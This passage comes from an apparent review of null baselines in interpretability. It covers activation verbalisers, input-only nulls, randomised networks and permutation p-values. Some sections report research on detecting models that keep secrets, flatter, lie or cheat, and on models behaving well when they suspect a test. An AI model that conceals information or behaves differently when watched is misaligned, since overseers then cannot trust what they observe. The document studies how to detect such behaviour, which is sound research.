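On average, neither Patchscopes nor LIT beats the null. Patchscopes does badly even though it produces one answer for each layer of the verbaliser and gets credit if any of them is right. LIT does significantly better than the null on both athlete tasks with Llama, a result the paper's summary of the table leaves out.

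LIT must use the activations despite the tie, because it has no other way to find out which country the text mentions. But it needs only the country's name from them, since the verbaliser can supply the currency from its own general knowledge. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the target's activations represented dollars.

A verbaliser might reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. To test whether this is possible, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15 of Llama, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Its scores were within 0.01 of those for the original text on all six tasks, so the reconstruction kept almost everything the tasks required. This method did at least as well as LIT at the same layer on four tasks, and worse on the two athlete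 tasks. The experiment shows that a verbaliser could answer this way, but not that it does.

### Facts that only the target has learned

A harder test needs questions whose answers are in the target's weights but not in its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and left the verbaliser unchanged. The input contained a person's name but none of these facts.

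They made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit the associations of the name, so someone called Maria Silva might well come from Brazil. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third, both the names and the facts were pure fantasy. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

| Facts the target learned | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
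| Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's high score of 0.72 in the first row disappears when the name no longer reveals the answer, so the first row alone would wrongly suggest a clear success. When the verbaliser received activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, because it was describing its own associations with the name.

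They then also taught the fantasy facts to the verbaliser, using a larger set of people and at most ten possible answers per question. LIT now averaged 0.24 over the six attributes and Patchscopes 0.35. The verbaliser could have learned to read the target's knowledge, so they repeated the test with a target that had never seen the biographies. A faithful description of that target should contain none of the facts, but LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list, but the scores did not depend on whether the target knew the facts. This is much stronger evidence against these verbalisers than the tie with the input-only null.

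The zeros in the last row of the table are harder to interpret. A verbaliser can't extract a fact that is missing from the activations it receives, and the target's activations may not encode a person's favourite food when it has processed only the name. On the larger set, even a linear probe trained for this task scored between 0.18 and 0.38.

Activation oracles have done somewhat better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test, with oracles that had never seen the biographies. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% with the full training data. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but more varied training made no clear difference there.

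Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In the game Taboo, the target model gives hints about a word such as "tree" but never says it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The word is in neither the input nor the oracle's training, so neither text inversion nor the oracle's general knowledge easily explains this result. Another secret is an instruction that appears in the prompt in encoded form. A reader who can decode it could recover it from the prompt alone, although Karvonen, Chua and colleagues say that nobody could.

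### How good is the reader of the text?

The result of an input-only null depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone.

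These results are compatible. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen3-8B had encoded but could not report when asked, which would be useful to someone auditing the model. A better reader could still find everything in the descriptions from the text alone. The comparison is also confounded, because the NLA had been trained to write descriptions and the Qwen3-8B that read the text had not. Giving Qwen3-8B similar training on the text would separate the benefit of the activations from that of the training.

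Bazzani and Mossing also found that an NLA can convey an activation by quoting the input. One version, which received activations from 12 consecutive positions, copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The 12-position version's descriptions let the second model reconstruct about 80% of the variance in the activations. As a null baseline, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached 64%. A good reconstruction score is therefore a poor measure of how much the description adds to the text.

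*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of activation oracles' apparent successes to text inversion or to the oracle's own abilities as a language model, and finds that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, agree about text inversion but think some of the bad scores came from how the oracles were tested. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". Its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

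Bauer and colleagues report one task on which an oracle beat the input-only null. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation, but 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it read the full text.

In the most realistic comparison so far, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that activation-reading tools did not help a language model predict the effects of edits to a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript already. NLA outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only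 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

This test favours the input-only null. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers points out that every correct answer comes from editing the input, so methods that use only inputs and outputs can do well by construction. He expects activations to be more useful where such edits are difficult, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects a test. He may be right, but there is little evidence either way. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note that most case studies with these tools in the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models do not report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone.

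### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

A verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge will often be right if it shares that knowledge with the target, which gives a model an advantage in explaining itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this advantage. They trained several models to describe what activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using SAE directions with existing descriptions as training examples.

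The experiment has two null baselines. The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training direction vᵢ with the largest dot product vᵢ · v and copies its description, which shows how well memorisation would do. The other is SelfIE with an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, using the best of five attempts. For new SAE directions, the table shows a language model's score for how well each description matched the existing one. For whole activations, it shows the correlation between the activity that the description predicts and the real activity. Both scores are out of 100.

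| Explainer | SAE directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target's own model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained self-explainer starts as a copy of the target, but training changes its weights while the target stays fixed, so it is not the unmodified black box that Wu and colleagues used as a null. The untrained model in the last row corresponds to their null. It is far behind on SAE directions but surprisingly close on whole activations, where it beats the nearest neighbour and both of the less closely related models.

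With self-access, the explainer scored about 6 points higher than Qwen3-8B on SAE directions and 29 points higher on whole activations. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, did just as well as the target itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. Qwen3-8B and the 70B model also needed an extra layer to translate the target's activations into their own format. When that layer was initialised randomly rather than trained in advance, the 70B model scored only 12.6 on whole activations. Much of the apparent benefit of self-access may therefore come from not having to translate.

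Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the explainer receives only text. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change if the hint were removed. A trained Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, a trained Llama 3.1 8B 58.1%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B 8.9%. The trained Qwen beat the trained Llama by 25 points, probably because it can work out its own answer to the question, while Llama has to predict Qwen's.

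A model that gives the same answers as another can still be a poor substitute for it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, removing one sentence of the prompt at a time. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in the answer accounted for 72% of the variance in the other's, but the effects of removing a sentence on one model accounted for only 45% of the variance in the effects on the other.

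*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses self-explanation to detect misbehaviour. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The training questions covered ordinary behaviour, such as how the model would respond to a prompt or what persona a hidden instruction had given it. The observer averaged an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 on five new tasks, which included detecting flattery, lies and attempts to cheat. Two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. The paper presents this gap as evidence for privileged access.

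That gap probably overstates the benefit. An external model without this training scored 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, so the two trained external models were weak baselines. When the observer and the external reader both reasoned before answering, they did about equally well.

Shared weights can also be a handicap if the target has learned to conceal something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that an oracle fine-tuned from a model that keeps a word secret has a blind spot for that word.

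## What does a null result show, and how should the baseline be run?

A null baseline tests only for what it removes. The table lists what can be inferred from each of five nulls. An explanation method beats a null if it scores better than the null or, for a saliency map, if the map changes when the model's weights change.

| Null | What it removes | What it leaves in place | If the method beats it | If it does not |
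|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the model being explained | Everything the model learned | The input, the architecture and any training of the explainer | The result depends on what the model learned | The input, architecture or explainer may produce the result alone |
| Model trained on shuffled labels | The true link between inputs and labels | Training, memorised examples and general features of the inputs | The result depends on the true link | Memorisation or general features may be enough |
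| Random explainer | What the explainer learned or computed about the model | The scoring formula and any model outputs the explainer gets for free | The content of the explanation improves the score | The formula or the free outputs may produce the score |
| Black box as its own explainer | The explainer's further training | Everything the model learned | The further training adds something the score can detect | The further training is unnecessary for this task, or the score misses its effect |
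| Input only | Access to the activations | The input and the reader's general knowledge | The activations gave this reader something it did not get from the input | There is no evidence that the activations added anything |

Control tasks, which give a probe random labels, belong with the random explainers.

### Necessary but not sufficient

To support the claim that training put something into a model, the trained model has to give a better result than the same model with random weights. Otherwise, the input and the architecture could be enough to explain the result. The weaker claim that a layer contains some information doesn't require a better result than random weights, since an untrained layer can contain that information too.

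Beating a null baseline is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. For example, randomising a network's weights would completely change their checksum, a short number that software computes from a file to detect changes. The checksum depends on every weight but explains nothing about the network's decisions.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that to find out whether a model uses the information a probe has found, a researcher has to remove or change that information and see whether the output changes as expected. Even then, the researcher knows only that the component matters, not what it does. In their example, temporarily silencing one song region in zebra finches stops the birds singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The results differ because the sudden silencing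 also disrupts circuits downstream. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to name the operation a component performs and predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

### When the method only ties

A tie can be the fault of the explainer, the score, the task or the null. Each has its own check.

| Possible fault | Further comparison | Result that points to it |
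|---|---|---|
| Score | Damage the explanation on purpose, or score one known to be correct | The damage makes little difference, or the correct explanation also ties |
| Explainer | Run the method and a rival on data with a known answer | The rival finds the answer and the method does not |
| Task | Switch to a task that a trained and an untrained model must solve differently | The method now wins |
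| Null | Remove more from the null, or test what it can still do | The null's score falls |

On artificial data, TopK sparse autoencoders found nearly all the planted directions and BatchTopK almost none, so BatchTopK's failure was not due to the data. With the soft-frozen decoder, the null baseline itself may be flawed, because its scores fell when Korznikov and colleagues restricted how far its directions could move.

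An explanation can also score badly because the black box is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama describes a photograph of a bird in which LIME correctly marks the body as important. When the body is hidden, the network still predicts a bird, so LIME does badly on the deletion test. He blames the network, which must predict reliably on images with pieces missing for the test to work. Retraining the network on such images, as ROAR does, is one way to check whether it is at fault.

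### Matching the null to the claim

Besides full randomisation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper by Méloux and colleagues, suggests randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained copy, or rotating the activations at random. Each suits a different claim. A random rotation scrambles the individual neurons, so it is a good null for the claim that neurons are special. But it preserves all distances and angles between activations, so it doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe and is useless as a null for one.

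Researchers also need to choose the size of the random weights. Training usually changes weight size, and a network with much smaller weights may pass on a weaker signal for reasons unrelated to what the trained network learned. Random weights with the trained network's means and variances, which Heap and colleagues used in some of their nulls, control for this. The network's actual initial weights are still the right null for measuring everything training added, including the change in scale. A researcher who uses only one of the two should say why.

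The null should also get the same tuning as the method. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings for the method and one for the null, and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The best of the 20 will, on average, score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Wu and colleagues' black-box null had this disadvantage because it had to use the slices that worked best for the trained proxy.

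Identical processing does not guarantee a neutral comparison. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, re-examined his earlier finding that an untrained image network was a better match than a trained one for brain scans of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see. The method measures how differently a network responds to the two images in each pair, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two sets of differences.

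On a second dataset, covering eight people, the untrained network led in none of 28 analyses when the brain data were normalised in the standard way. Without normalisation, it led in one of the 28, by 0.116, and did so for all eight people. The unnormalised data contained a response pattern common to all the images, which made the comparison depend mostly on how strongly each image activated the brain and the network. After that common component was removed from both the brain and network data, the untrained network trailed by 0.009.

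With a fitted linear readout, the trained network did better than the randomly initialised one on both datasets. But under the same readout, a baseline that used only brightness and local contrast did better than every network, so beating random weights would have been a poor reason to call the trained network a good model of V1. Leutenegger recommends reporting how the ranking depends on the normalisation and repeating the analysis on another dataset. He also reports that 24 of his 88 advance predictions failed, a kind of detail most papers leave out.

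More than one null may be worth running. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, a 2026 study of models trained on biological data, at least 15 of 141 hypotheses had large effects that disappeared under strict controls. One of the largest effects was positive in all six subsets of the data but survived comparison with the nulls in only one.

### How many null runs?

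Random networks vary, so one null run gives a poor idea of what chance can produce. With several runs, we can calculate a randomisation p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as good) / (1 + number of null runs)

If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the null scores. Among 20 such scores, it would come first one time in 20. The number of null runs therefore limits how small p can be:

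| Null runs | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

If one run of the trained method is compared with three null runs, the p-value cannot be below 0.25, however large the trained run's lead. More runs of either kind lower this limit. With three of each, the six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if all three trained runs beat all three null runs, the one-sided p-value is 0.05.

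*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1s and reporting the plain fraction of null runs that did as well produces too many false positives. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05, a result passes under the plain fraction even if one null run beat it. By chance alone, a result would pass in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time.

The threshold in *PhysSAE* is lenient in the same way. For the equations used to develop the method, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the values from 20 null networks. By the usual calculation, this is just above the second-highest value, so a finding can pass even though one null network did better.

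Small errors in p become serious when a researcher tests many things at once. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no later correction could remove them. At the same rate, a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 latents would produce about 74 zeros. Keeping the 1s in p = (b + 1)/(m + 1) prevents this, but a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would then require about 1.5 million null runs. Comparing the best latent with the best latent from each null run takes far fewer runs. This is a single test, so 19 runs can be enough. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

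According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact for shuffled labels if, in addition, every shuffle produces a different labelling and none reproduces the original. Phipson and Smyth find that if shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value that is slightly too large, which is safer than one that is too small.

Méloux and colleagues applied the same formula to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each:

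- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat random guessing. On no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of BERT. At the usual 0.05 threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well on each layer.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the null, because the vectors for individual words already carry much of the information.
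- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the researchers randomised a small Pythia model but kept its trained word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the null.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences and BERT's lead over the random baseline grew in the later layers. A test at the 0.05 level still passes up to one random network in 20, so Méloux and colleagues overstate the case when they write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation.

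### Models and datasets as the unit of replication

A p-value computed from 100 random networks applies only to one trained model on one dataset. Using more images or passages makes each score more precise, but 10,000 images run through the same random network still count as one null run.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with brain recordings and is unusually clear about its scope. Its random-weight models show what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout. Its statistics generalise to new training runs of the same design, but not to new people or texts, which would have required separate results for each person and text.

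For a claim about a method in general, the replications should be different models or datasets. If the method beats its null on all of n independent datasets, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for four datasets and 0.031 for five. Leutenegger used this kind of test on five training runs, which give 2⁵ = 32 possible sign combinations. Repeated splits of one dataset do not count as independent replications, because they share records. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found the same difference between two versions of LIME on all ten splits of a census dataset, but warned against counting the splits as ten datasets.

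### Scores relative to the null

A p-value doesn't show how large an improvement is. For errors, where lower is better, a normalised score does:

score = 1 − error / null error

A score of 1 means no error, 0 means no better than the null, and a negative score means worse. On CEBaB, the black box used as its own explainer had an L2 error of 0.80 for BERT. The scores of the other two methods are then:

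trained proxy: 1 − 0.45 / 0.80 = 44%

S-Learner: 1 − 0.74 / 0.80 = 7.5%

The raw errors of 0.45 and 0.74 don't show how little the S-Learner improved on the null. The same calculation on the LSTM gives 26% for the proxy and 0% for the S-Learner. Even a perfect explainer would score below 100% on this benchmark.

Burger's target-model skill is the same formula with a reference predictor in place of the null. The error is the average squared difference between the black box's probabilities and those of a simpler model fitted to imitate it near one input. The reference predictor is a constant equal to the black box's average output on the points used for fitting.

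He tested this on a small neural network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. He chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, fitted a logistic regression around each, and measured the error at different distances:

| Distance from the location | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| Over 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.795 |
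| All test points | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The logistic regression had a high overall skill of 0.742, but it was only modestly better than a constant near the input being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points lay within 0.3 of that input, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance farther away.

A constant is also an easy reference to beat. Selbæk and Hammer scored induced predictors with R², which is the skill score formula with a constant as the reference. SHAP scored 0.82 on this measure, but it would score about 0.19 with their table of binned predictions as the reference. Both figures are correct, so a skill score means little unless the researcher names the reference.

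### Estimates of uncertainty need a null too

Some methods also estimate the uncertainty of their explanations. A common approach is to train several copies of a network from different starting points (an ensemble), explain each copy's prediction, and report the average and spread of the explanations. Users are supposed to treat a large spread as a sign that the explanation is uncertain.

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) adapts both of the 2018 randomisation tests to check this. The spread should grow as more layers become random, and it should be larger for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on true labels. On California house price data, only ensembles passed both tests consistently. With Flipout, which draws the weights afresh from a learned distribution for each prediction, the spread shrank as the weights became random,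 so users would have received less warning about a network that had lost what it learned.

Ensembles may have an unfair advantage in the weight test. If each copy gets its own random weights, the copies will usually disagree, whether or not their spread was a good guide to errors before randomisation.

The evidence on images is weaker because the researchers measured whether the spread maps changed, not whether the spread grew. They say that Integrated Gradients passes both tests on CIFAR-10 when the spread comes from dropout. But after they shuffled the labels, its spread map still had an SSIM of 0.894 with the original. In their example of weight randomisation, the spread map became almost blank. This looks like falling uncertainty, which would fail their own criterion.

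### The case for statistical inference

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every claim about a network's workings as a statistical estimate, with a stated target, a measure of uncertainty and a null. Correcting for multiple tests removes the 2009 dead-salmon result that their title refers to, but brain imaging had other problems that the correction could not solve. In one later study, research groups reached different results from the same data and question. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has similar problems.

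They define an interpretability task by the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. They are mainly concerned that several incompatible explanations can answer the questions equally well. In a small example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting every unit outside it to 0.

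| Proposed circuit | Output matches the network? | Correct when A is forced to 1? | Correct when B is forced to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | yes | yes | no |
| B only | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

The ordinary test gives all three circuits a perfect score. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because two are tied for smallest. A null baseline wouldn't help either, because all three would beat a circuit that always outputs 0. Only the extra interventions identify the correct circuit, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do that.

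Burger's census experiment shows something similar with LIME. Shuffling all the feature columns in the data used for fitting changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, but the explanations imitated the black box about equally well, with an average error of 0.00656 against 0.00642.

Méloux and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. They reply that many of the improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies, even if they aren't called that. The second is that a network implements one true algorithm, but anyone who believes this still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. The third is that explanations should be judged purely by their usefulness, but a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null.

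These replies are convincing within their scope, but they don't resolve a harder problem. Researchers using the framework choose the questions and the permitted explanations, so they can favour the answer they prefer. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and ask only that researchers report their choices. They also exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and studies of what human users understand.

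The extra work can take little computation. Some nulls, such as a random rotation of the activations, take a single pass through the network or less, and 20 null runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Papers seem to rarely state their assumptions, though. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers that make causal claims and found that none had a section on the assumptions those claims need. They had picked the papers deliberately, but a further check of 30 papers by two people also found no such sections. Many of the papers instead cited a good score on a validation measure as support for the causal claim.
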